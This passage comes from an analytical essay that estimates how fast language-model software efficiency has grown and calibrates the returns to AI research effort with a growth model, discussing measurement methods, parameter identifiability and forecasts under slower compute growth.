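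Newer models are usually also bigger, so a simple comparison would mix better software with more compute. Ho and colleagues separated the two with a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it trains on:

loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants estimated from the data. The usual version adds a minimum loss that no model can beat, but the data could not pin this down, and including it made little difference to the doubling time. To represent progress, they let the effective values of N and D grow with time t, in years:

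loss = a/(N e^(nt))^p + b/(D e^(dt))^q

A model built one year later performs as if it had e^n times as many parameters (N) and e^d times as much data (D). Developers can therefore reach the same loss while shrinking N at rate n and D at rate d. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the compute needed falls at rate g_A = n + d.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a growth rate of 0.99 a year, or 2.7-fold growth each year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold (own arithmetic). Pooling the ten best versions gives a doubling time of 7.8 months, or 2.9-fold growth each year. Later work usually rounds these results to a tripling each year.

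Dividing growth rates is safest if progress was steady. Ho and colleagues checked whether it was by letting the rate of progress in their model change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the break whichever year they chose, but the difference was large only for 2017. They had too little data to detect a modest change, so steady growth is plausible but far from established.

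Individual inventions could also bring large gains. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

A bigger problem is that developers adopted better software and larger scale at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation also assumes that every lab has equally good software on a given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 study, calls that assumption clearly false. He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. If that refers to the continuous rate, g_A would be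 0.11 a year and r about 0.1 (own arithmetic). This is an extreme case, but the published interval does not allow for it.

Nobody has directly observed the full gain either. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold improvement, but the dataset contains no example of even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues point out that early researchers rarely trained models with very large amounts of compute, which makes such an example unlikely. They still warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

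Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Over the seven years to 2026, that gives a similar rate of 0.94 a year, or 2.5-fold (own arithmetic). They give no source for the 700-fold figure, and training time can also fall because software makes fuller use of each chip. If the figure is about right, progress towards this fixed and now modest target was roughly as fast in recent years as in the decade before, even though research effort was far larger. A field on a balanced growth path would show that pattern.

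### Estimates that include post-training

A model's loss on Wikipedia text does not capture most of what post-training adds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would take, that an AI agent completes in half its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

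They assumed that the time horizon H depends on effective compute, T × A, where T is training compute. If a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by η percent, then

g_H = η(g_T + g_A), and therefore g_A = g_H/η − g_T

Estimating η requires models that share software but differ in compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two openly available model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found an η of 0.454. They estimate g_A at 1.265 a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold (own arithmetic).

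The interval is so wide partly because g_A is the difference between two large numbers. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19, and dividing by 0.454 gives growth of 2.62 in effective compute, of which training compute accounts for about 1.35. If η were 0.40, g_A would be 1.6, or fivefold a year (own arithmetic). An η that low is quite possible for frontier models, because the gains from extra compute level off somewhat among the largest models in the two families.

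Another approach combines many tests into one scale of capability. AI models soon score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

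Within a family of models that share a training recipe, they then fitted

capability = k ln T + s

where k measures the effect of training compute and s measures software quality. The three Llama generations gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, s rose by 0.297 a year. One year of software progress therefore did as much as raising ln T by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which corresponds to about sixfold growth in efficiency. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest software quality at each date, they got about ninefold.

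These estimates depend heavily on k. The slope from Llama 2 gives fourfold growth a year and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, but each family has only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not find a reason to exclude it. The full range of their estimates is from no growth to 50-fold growth a year.

Epoch AI's newsletter article gives the broadest estimate, which covers all training. Its best guess, a judgement based on the literature, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Anson Ho writes that existing estimates do not fully capture post-training because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

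Comparisons of particular models suggest that 10-fold efficiency growth a year may be too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI notes that the models' designs do not seem different enough to explain such a large gap, although better training data could account for part of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies efficiency growth of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

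*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives the highest estimate in the range. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with record-low training compute and fits a line to the decline. A weighted average of those lines gives about 60-fold a year, but the weights are subjective. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and can produce absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

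Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can also make catching up appear to need very little compute. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of a model called BERT with only 3 percent of its training compute. This saves compute for anyone who already has BERT, but the 3 percent figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation cannot fully explain it.

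| Measure | Yearly multiple | Range | g_A (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 0.99 |
| Training needed for GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.5× | not given | 0.94 |
| METR time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5× | 1.9–37× | 1.27 |
| Capability index, most capable models (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 6× | 1–50× | 1.77 |
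| Capability index, best software (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 9× | 3–40× | 2.2 |
| Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 10× | 2–50× | 2.30 |
| Least compute to reach a capability level (MIRI) | 60× | not given | 4.1 |

Some conversions in the table are own arithmetic.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that agree more closely. The 2024 baseline has a halving time of 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses that progress is about fourfold a year, which implies 6 months. Price trends among open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, imply about threefold a year, or 7.5 months. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the price of using a model and the compute needed to train one could easily fall at different speeds.

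### Has progress sped up?

The estimates that include post-training are mostly higher and rely more on recent models. Software progress may therefore have accelerated, and dividing growth rates understates r while progress is speeding up.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. They also note METR's finding that the time horizon's doubling time may have shortened in 2024, from seven months to four. If training compute kept growing at 1.35 a year and η stayed at 0.454, a four-month doubling time would imply a g_A of about 3.2, or 25-fold a year (own arithmetic). Such a high figure could reflect a jump in software progress or a value of η that is wrong for the newest models.

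Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in late 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching from conventional models to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A jump of that size can account for much of the progress measured over a short period. For example, if efficiency grew 10-fold a year for two years and reasoning supplied one factor of 10, all other progress would have supplied the remaining factor of 10, or about 3.2-fold a year (own arithmetic).

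In the growth model, this would be a one-time rise in A, like the one from Stockfish's neural network. An r calculated from those two years would be about twice as high as one calculated from the other progress alone. But if reasoning also made a new set of improvements possible, as that network seems to have done, excluding reasoning as a one-time gain would also be wrong.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

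All of these methods assume that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may not be true. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that cuts compute needs by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations but by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of 2012 to 2023, which together reduced compute needs by a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for improvements they did not test bring the total to about 76, far short of 22,000. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

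Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of this gain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM's measured slope would change the total considerably. The rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, are based on these findings.

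If this is right, there is no single A. Researchers can measure efficiency at a stated scale against a stated older design, and both choices affect the growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays constant at 2-fold when measured against a plain transformer, even though nothing new is invented during the series.

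Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, 63 percent annual growth in efficiency relative to an LSTM means that efficiency rises roughly as the 0.35 power of training compute. Scaling up an existing design would add 0.49 a year to measured efficiency, about half of the baseline rate of 0.99 (own arithmetic).

The law of motion attributes all growth in A to research effort. Removing the 0.49 from the baseline would lower r from 0.86 to 0.43. But this probably goes too far, because researchers had to invent the transformer, and its growing advantage is a return on their work. The value of 0.86 describes what research produced while training runs were growing quickly, and it may be much too high when they are not.

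The historical data are not enough to determine how much of the progress depended on scale. Ho and colleagues also fitted equations in which newer models benefit more from added size and data, and these predicted the results nearly as well as their preferred equation. Recent experience suggests that not all progress depends on scale. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

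### Better data as a source of efficiency

Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter text heavily, generate synthetic examples, and pay people to write material aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. These changes count towards A because they can all reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

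If data accounts for much of the progress, research effort should include the resources used to produce that data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for post-training. The formula counts only staff and experiment compute, so it leaves out payments to outside suppliers.

Suppose that data made up a fifth of research spending and grew at 2.0 a year, while the rest of research effort grew at 1.15. The combined rate would be 1.32, and a tripling of efficiency each year would imply an r of 0.83 instead of 0.96 (own arithmetic, with invented figures for data). If data grew more slowly than the other inputs, r would be above 0.96. Nobody has published a long enough series on data spending to tell whether it grew faster or slower than the other inputs.

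### Three calibrations

Ho and Whitfill made the most direct calculation in 2025. They divided a g_A of 1.1, equivalent to tripling each year, by the 1.15 calculated from OpenAI's inputs, which gave an r of 0.96. Whitfill and colleagues quote the result as about 0.95. They also cite a lower figure for the growth of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. Using it would raise r only modestly, to about 1.07 (own arithmetic), because labour's weight is one third.

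A calculation from an online exchange in the same year arrived at 1.5. It assumed that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, compute 4-fold and labour 1.6-fold. The compute weight of 0.4 came from a guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Then

g_R = (0.4 × ln 4) + (0.6 × ln 1.6) = 0.84

and r = ln 3.5/0.84 = 1.5.

The labour figure makes this result hard to compare with the others. It assumes the workforce doubles each year, after an allowance for falling average quality, and then raises that growth to the power of 0.7 to account for duplicated work. The exponent λ, which applies to all research effort, already accounts for duplication. Without the 0.7 exponent, labour doubles each year, g_R is 0.97 and r is 1.3. With the unadjusted headcount, which roughly tripled each year, r is 1.03 (own arithmetic). Most of the gap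 between 1.5 and 0.96 therefore comes from how one counts researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) made the simplest calculation. They assumed that efficiency, staff and experiment compute each triple every year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

| Calibration | g_A | Compute growth | Labour growth | Compute weight | g_R | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
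| Online exchange, 2025 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| The same without the duplication discount | 1.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | any | 1.10 | 1.0 |

These three estimates of r are not independent, because all of them assume that efficiency grew between 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues take their figure directly from the 2024 baseline. If that baseline is wrong, the close agreement between 0.96 and 1 is very weak evidence for either value.

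The periods also differ, since the baseline covers 2012 to 2023 and the OpenAI input figures start in late 2022. If research effort on language models had grown at only 0.7 a year during the earlier period, the baseline would imply an r of 1.4 (own arithmetic). Comparing recent inputs with recent measures of efficiency would avoid this problem, but those measures are much less precise.

### Counting papers

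Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using the number of OpenAlex papers tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning" as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Their central estimate for language models is above one and higher than their estimate of 1.26 for computer vision, though the uncertainty is large.

A measure that leaves out compute should give a higher r. If efficiency tripled each year, an r above 1.26 means the number of papers grew at less than about 0.87 a year (own arithmetic), well below the 1.3 for OpenAI's compute. A paper count also misses unpublished work inside companies, but it is a useful check on the lab figures because it includes universities.

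### What other fields would have predicted

Testing the prediction on language models requires a value of r from another source, because calculating r from their growth and then using it to explain that same growth is circular. With research effort growing at 1.15 a year, the value of 0.32 for the American economy predicts that efficiency will grow 1.4-fold a year. The fitted value for Stockfish, 0.83, predicts 2.6-fold growth. For computer vision, the estimate based on authors alone, 1.45, predicts 5.3-fold growth, and the illustrative value that includes compute, 0.9, predicts 2.8-fold. The value of about 5 for computer chips predicts more than 300-fold growth (own arithmetic).

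The predictions based on chess and vision come close to the measured rates, which is mildly encouraging because those fields are the most similar to language modeling. But the values of r for both fields are very uncertain. Someone who knew only that r varies from 0.3 to 5 between fields could not have predicted even roughly how fast language models would improve.

### The r implied by each measured rate

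The next table divides five measured rates by the central estimate of research effort growth, 1.15, and by the lower and upper values that are hard to exclude. These calculations are our own.

| Efficiency growth per year | g_A | r if g_R = 0.7 | r if g_R = 1.15 | r if g_R = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small scale) | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2.5× (frontier scale) | 0.92 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
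| 3× (rounded baseline) | 1.10 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 3.5× (time horizon) | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 10× (best guess for all training) | 2.30 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

At the central estimate of research effort growth, r equals one when efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. The intervals for the 2024 baseline, the time-horizon estimate, the capability index and Epoch AI's best guess all include that rate, so none of them can show whether r is above or below one. If the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, research effort grows at only 0.28 a year. Even the 1.5-fold rate then implies an r of 1.4, and the 2024 baseline implies an r of nearly 4.

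## Which parameter values fit the record

The growth model's steady-rate formula has three unknowns (λ, β and ε), but a period of smooth exponential growth gives only one equation, even if the growth rates for language models and their inputs are known exactly. Many sets of values therefore fit the past equally well, though they imply different responses to a change in the inputs.

### Different exponents with the same ratio

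In the calibration based on OpenAI's inputs, efficiency grows at 1.10 a year and research effort at 1.15, so r is 0.96. Any pair of exponents with that ratio gives the same steady rate. The table compares three such pairs (own arithmetic).

| λ | β | Steady g_A | Half-life of adjustment | Immediate rise in g_A if research effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 7 months | 100% |
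| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 18 months | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 3 years | 15% |

With λ at 0.2, extra effort speeds up research much less than with λ at 1, but past progress also slows research much less. These two differences cancel as long as effort grows at a constant rate, so the three pairs differ only in how fast growth adjusts after a disturbance.

Real progress is never perfectly smooth, so values near these fit as well. The equation for the error from dividing growth rates can be rearranged as

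ln(g_T/g_0) = λ ln(R_T/R_0) − β ln(A_T/A_0)

where the subscripts 0 and T mark the start and the end. Over three years at the rates above, ln R rises by 3.45 and ln A by 3.30. Suppose we know only that g_A ended those years at somewhere between half and twice its starting value. The next table shows which values of β are then possible (own arithmetic).

| λ | β | r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 to 1.26 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
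| 0.4 | 0.21 to 0.63 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.42 | 0.5 or more |
| 0 | −0.21 to 0.21 | no meaningful value |

A negative β would mean that past progress makes further progress easier. The lower λ is, the less we can learn even about r from three years of fairly steady growth.

### How much of r belongs to researchers

The compute weight ε adds another unknown. With labour growing at 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, the steady-rate equation is

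r[1.3ε + 0.85(1−ε)] = 1.1

Every value of ε from zero to one has an r that solves it (own arithmetic):

| ε | r | Labour's contribution, r(1−ε) | Compute's contribution, rε | Eventual gain in efficiency from doubling researchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0 | 2.5× |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.7× |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.2× |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | none |

Because the two inputs grew at fairly similar rates, r changes by only about a third across the table. Labour's contribution falls from 1.29 to zero, and the growth record gives almost no indication of where in that range the true value lies. A second period would help only if staff and compute had grown in clearly different proportions.

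Labour's contribution matters most for forecasts in which AI systems do the research. If the stock of chips for experiments stays fixed, effort grows only through labour, so runaway progress requires r(1−ε), rather than r, to exceed one. With the growth rates used here, that happens only if ε is below 0.16 (own arithmetic).

### Why 67 years of data were not enough

Economic statistics show how hard it is to separate the exponents. Erdil and colleagues had annual figures for American productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014, a much longer record than anyone has for AI software. The data came from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research input as spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

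Estimating λ and β separately requires periods when research effort was unusually high or low for the level of productivity reached. If effort and productivity always rise together, a strong effect of effort offset by fast-growing difficulty looks the same as a weak effect offset by slow-growing difficulty. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the two series reduces n observations to an effective n(1 − ρ²). The correlation in the American data was 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three independent ones. At that correlation, matching 30 independent observations would take nearly six centuries of data (own arithmetic).

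The fitted exponents were correspondingly imprecise. Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The range within two standard errors of the λ estimate runs from about −0.3 to 3.0, which includes every value in the first table. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, the λ estimate was negative six times. A formal test did not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13).

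The ratio r was much easier to estimate, with a median of 0.25 and a standard error of only 0.06 among the resampled fits with a positive λ. Bloom and colleagues had set λ to 1 and estimated β from there. That is a reasonable way to get the ratio, but their β of about 3 depends on the assumed λ.

There is far less data on AI software. The law of motion has three parameters (λ, β and θ), so fitting it requires growth rates from at least three periods, or four if the model includes random noise. Splitting research effort into staff and compute adds another unknown. The main estimate for language models is a single average rate, and a search for changes in that rate could detect only large ones.

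Erdil and colleagues found the same pattern in the four software fields for which they had only one average each. The top of the 90 percent interval is 20 to 30 times the bottom for λ and 3 to 13 times the bottom for r (own arithmetic), though their prior assumptions helped narrow the intervals for r.

### Could efficiency follow a trend of its own?

If λ is zero, measured research effort has no effect on progress. If β is zero too, efficiency grows at the constant rate θ, as in older growth models in which technology improves for reasons outside the model. A steady rate of 1.1 a year fits this account as well as it fits any pair of exponents in the first table.

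Erdil and colleagues argue that an input measure should at least outperform the assumption of no effect before anyone uses it to make predictions, and that often none does. They conclude that the US data give no particular support to the idea that a growing number of researchers drove productivity. Any good reasons to believe it would have to come from outside those data.

This account cannot be literally true of AI, because somebody has to develop new training methods. A weaker version is plausible, in which progress may depend mainly on a few exceptional researchers whose number has hardly changed, or on ideas from neighbouring fields. Headcounts and chip budgets would then rise alongside efficiency without causing much of the improvement.

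AI companies' spending on researchers and chips is some evidence against even the weaker version, but less than it seems, because a lab can profit from finding an idea a month before its rivals even if the field as a whole moves no faster. The Stockfish record is more direct evidence that effort matters, though reverse causation could also explain it.

A change in how fast inputs grow would be a better test, and one may already have happened. Suppose research effort on language models grew at 0.7 a year before late 2022 and at 1.15 afterwards. With a constant r, the steady rate of efficiency growth would have risen by about 64 percent (own arithmetic), whereas a trend independent of inputs would have continued unchanged. Measurements based on prediction loss show no such rise, but some that include post-training suggest one. With λ at 0.2, much of the rise would still be to come, so the test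 is inconclusive so far.

### Estimates of λ from other research

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of how strongly the output of new knowledge responds to research inputs (λ). The average was about 0.2, which implies a great deal of duplicated work.

AI's λ is probably higher than 0.2. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that measured inputs by labour, as the growth model partly does, and in studies that used instrumental variables, which reduce the problem of reverse causation by relying on outside causes of changes in the inputs. A poor input measure can also make λ look too low. Erdil and colleagues give the example of patent counts, which can jump after a change in the law without any change in research. A study that used them as the input would find that progress barely responded.

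However, estimates were lower in samples of only rich countries, where most leading AI labs are. There was also some evidence of publication bias, and if journals preferred clear positive effects, the true average is below 0.2. None of the figures comes from AI research, so I would treat 0.2 as a low but possible value.

*Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, the companion paper by Neves and Sequeira (2018), covers how much existing knowledge helps researchers produce more. Erdil and colleagues summarise its result as weakly diminishing returns, which implies a β somewhat above zero. That is compatible with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.21, but the two averages come from many fields and measures, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable r.

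### The values in GATE

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* uses defaults of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software. The λ is the rounded Stockfish estimate, and the β is 0.4 divided by 1.25, a typical r for the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. These defaults therefore summarize that study and add no separate evidence.

The documentation also gives λ as 0.14, mostly because *GATE* models the effect of research spending rather than research labour. *GATE*'s developers assume that 1 percent more spending adds only 0.35 percent more labour, and multiplying the labour value of 0.4 by 0.35 gives 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives 0.44, which is the return to doubling spending and is not comparable with the 1.25 for labour.

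The documentation's table of software parameters contains an error. It lists a default λ of 0.0625 and a range that starts at 0.14, but these two numbers are apparently swapped. The hardware table has them the other way round, and the listed software value of θ, 0.0307, follows from 0.14 but not from 0.0625 (own arithmetic).

The conversion from spending to labour is also questionable, because the Stockfish study measured tests, not staff. Doubling a budget may come much closer to doubling the number of tests than the number of good programmers. If so, the λ for spending should be nearer 0.4 than 0.14.

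*GATE* also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times the 2025 level, and progress slows as efficiency approaches the cap. If the underlying growth rate stayed at 1.1 a year, the cap would lower actual growth by about a fifth within two years (own arithmetic). An analyst who ignored the cap could mistake that slowdown for a higher β.

### A compute weight of 0.2

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) combines compute and labour in a Cobb–Douglas function that gives compute a weight of 0.20 and labour 0.80. It measures compute as the processing power of all computers owned by American businesses, and labour as the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. It compares the combined input with papers, patents, chess ratings, two machine-learning benchmarks and an index built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

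Douglas and Verstyuk took the weight from payroll's share of value added in the American research and development industry, rather than estimating it from these data, and fitted only the vertical position of each curve. The fit looks good, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) between 0.66 for image classification and 0.93 for patents. But almost any combination of rising inputs will track a rising output fairly well, so the fit is weak evidence for a weight of 0.20 over, say, 0.40.

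The headline pattern, in which papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two, does not settle the parameter values either. A weight of 0.2 on computing accounts for that five-to-one ratio in growth rates only if the workforce contributed no growth (own arithmetic).

The payroll share is also a doubtful guide to AI labs. It covers research in every science, including many fields that need few computers. Value added excludes services bought from other companies, so compute's share would omit rented computing, a large expense for many AI developers. Douglas and Verstyuk consider 0.2 a possible upper bound, because the part that does not go to payroll also pays for things like energy. The budget figures that suggest about two thirds are more relevant to today's labs, though a low weight may better describe the earlier decades of AI research.

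At ε = 0.2, the growth rates used above give an r of 1.17 and a labour contribution of 0.94. At ε = 2/3, the labour contribution falls to 0.32 (own arithmetic). For fully automated research, the choice between an industry-wide payroll share and a few lab budgets as the source for ε therefore matters more than most of the disagreement about how fast efficiency grew.

### What the record excludes

Romer's original assumption, with λ at 1 and β at 0, does not fit the record. Three years of research effort growing at 1.15 a year would have raised g_A more than 30-fold. With β at 0, even a λ of 0.4 would have raised it fourfold, and none of the measurements suggests that large an increase. A low λ with a high β makes g_A too low instead. With λ at 0.2 and β at 1, the observed gains in efficiency would have cut g_A by more than nine tenths (own arithmetic).

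The possible values have β roughly equal to λ, with λ anywhere from about 0.2 to 1. Values of λ above 1 would mean that adding researchers immediately makes each of them more productive. The growth record does not rule this out, but it is hard to reconcile with the amount of duplicated work in most fields. Very low values of both exponents, which amount to a trend independent of inputs, also remain possible.

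The evidence for ε comes from budgets. Values near zero or one are hard to believe because labs pay large sums for both researchers and compute, but anything from 0.2 to nearly 0.9 has some support. I would choose central values of about 0.4 for λ and β and two thirds for ε, though the first figure depends heavily on one chess program.

Forecasters should choose λ and r and calculate β from them, rather than vary λ and β independently. In *GATE*, the intended ranges are 0.0625 to 1 for λ and 0.1 to 1 for β. Combining the extremes gives values of λ/β from 0.06 to 10 (own arithmetic), most of which contradict past efficiency growth.

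### Data that would separate the possibilities

An abrupt change in the growth of research effort would reveal λ if someone measured efficiency precisely enough. If effort growth halved from 1.15 to 0.575 a year, then two years later g_A would be 0.66 with λ at 1, 0.81 with λ at 0.4 and 0.92 with λ at 0.2 (own arithmetic, keeping r at 0.96). The published interval for language-model pre-training runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, which includes all three. A lab could measure efficiency more precisely by retraining to the same target every few months with its latest methods.

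The change should also have a cause unrelated to how promising the research looks. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Residents' objections have little to do with the state of AI research, so comparing labs that lost capacity with labs that did not could be informative. But a lab can rent chips elsewhere or take them from other uses, which would leave its experiments unaffected.

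Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to run a randomised trial, which would avoid that problem. Some teams might get twice the staff, some twice the compute and some twice both. If λ is 0.4 and ε is two thirds, doubling staff should speed up progress by about 10 percent, doubling compute by 20 percent and doubling both by 32 percent (own arithmetic). If doubling both sped up progress by more than the two separate gains compounded, that would show that researchers and compute are complements, contrary to the Cobb–Douglas form.

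The trial would measure λ and ε directly. A team's work over a few months would barely change the overall difficulty of research, so β would still have to come from the long-run record.

The trial would need many teams because luck matters so much in research. If the progress of otherwise identical teams typically varied by about 50 percent, detecting the effect of doubled compute would take around 115 teams in each group. With a tenfold difference in compute, about 11 per group would be enough (own arithmetic, for an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance level). Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human staff with AI systems to lower the cost. The result would then apply to AI researchers, who may need more or fewer experiments than people do.

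A trial would also fail to capture some of the duplication that happens when every lab expands at once. A team with extra chips may find an idea sooner, but the field gains little if another lab was about to find it. The trial would therefore tend to overstate λ for the whole industry.

Lab spending records would be easier to obtain. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on each research input over time, separate figures for researchers and engineers, and the training compute of models released since 2024. The spending shares would narrow the range for ε if labs choose their inputs sensibly, and the compute figures would improve estimates of g_A.

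Monthly records would be more useful than annual ones because a lab's compute can jump within weeks when a large data centre opens, while its staff hardly changes. The opening date depends mostly on construction plans made years before. Comparing a series of such jumps with regular measurements of efficiency could give an estimate of λε, which is how strongly progress responds to compute alone.

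## What the formula predicts when input growth changes

The calibration based on OpenAI's inputs uses r = 0.96, ε = 2/3, compute growth of 1.3 a year and staff growth of 0.85 a year. It gives an efficiency growth rate of 1.10 a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. That pace may not last, because chips or money may run short and AI systems may take over research that people do now.

### Slower compute growth

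If compute growth halves to 0.65 and staff growth stays the same, the steady rate is

g_A = 0.96 × [(2/3 × 0.65) + (1/3 × 0.85)] = 0.69

and efficiency doubles every 12 months. If compute stops growing, the rate is 0.27 and the doubling time is about 2.5 years. But the slowdown would not arrive at once. Research effort stays at its current level when its growth slows, so g_A starts from 1.10 and drifts down, and slower input growth makes the drift itself slower. The table gives the steady doubling time and the doubling time three years after the change (own arithmetic).

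| Growth of compute and staff (per year) | Steady doubling time | After three years, λ = 1 | After three years, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 0.85 (baseline) | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 0.65 and 0.85 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 0.65 and 0.43 | 15 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 0 and 0.85 | 2.5 years | 21 months | 14 months |

With λ at 0.4, the doubling time would only double within three years if compute growth stopped. Anyone looking at efficiency data from that period could easily conclude that compute mattered little.

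Capabilities would slow more than efficiency, because training runs would also stop getting bigger. Whitfill and colleagues calculate the effect on METR's time horizon. Partly for simplicity, they assume that experiment compute is the only research input, which is equivalent to setting ε to one, and they acknowledge that this rules out runaway progress from software alone. They also assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth rate.

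Including staff as an input changes the result only a little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They put the 0.67 weight on labour, though Ho and Whitfill, whom they cite for it, put it on compute. With compute growing at 1.3, the cut is 43 percent if the weight is on labour and 47 percent if it is on compute (own arithmetic). The slip therefore hardly matters here, but it would matter a great deal in a forecast where AI supplies the labour.

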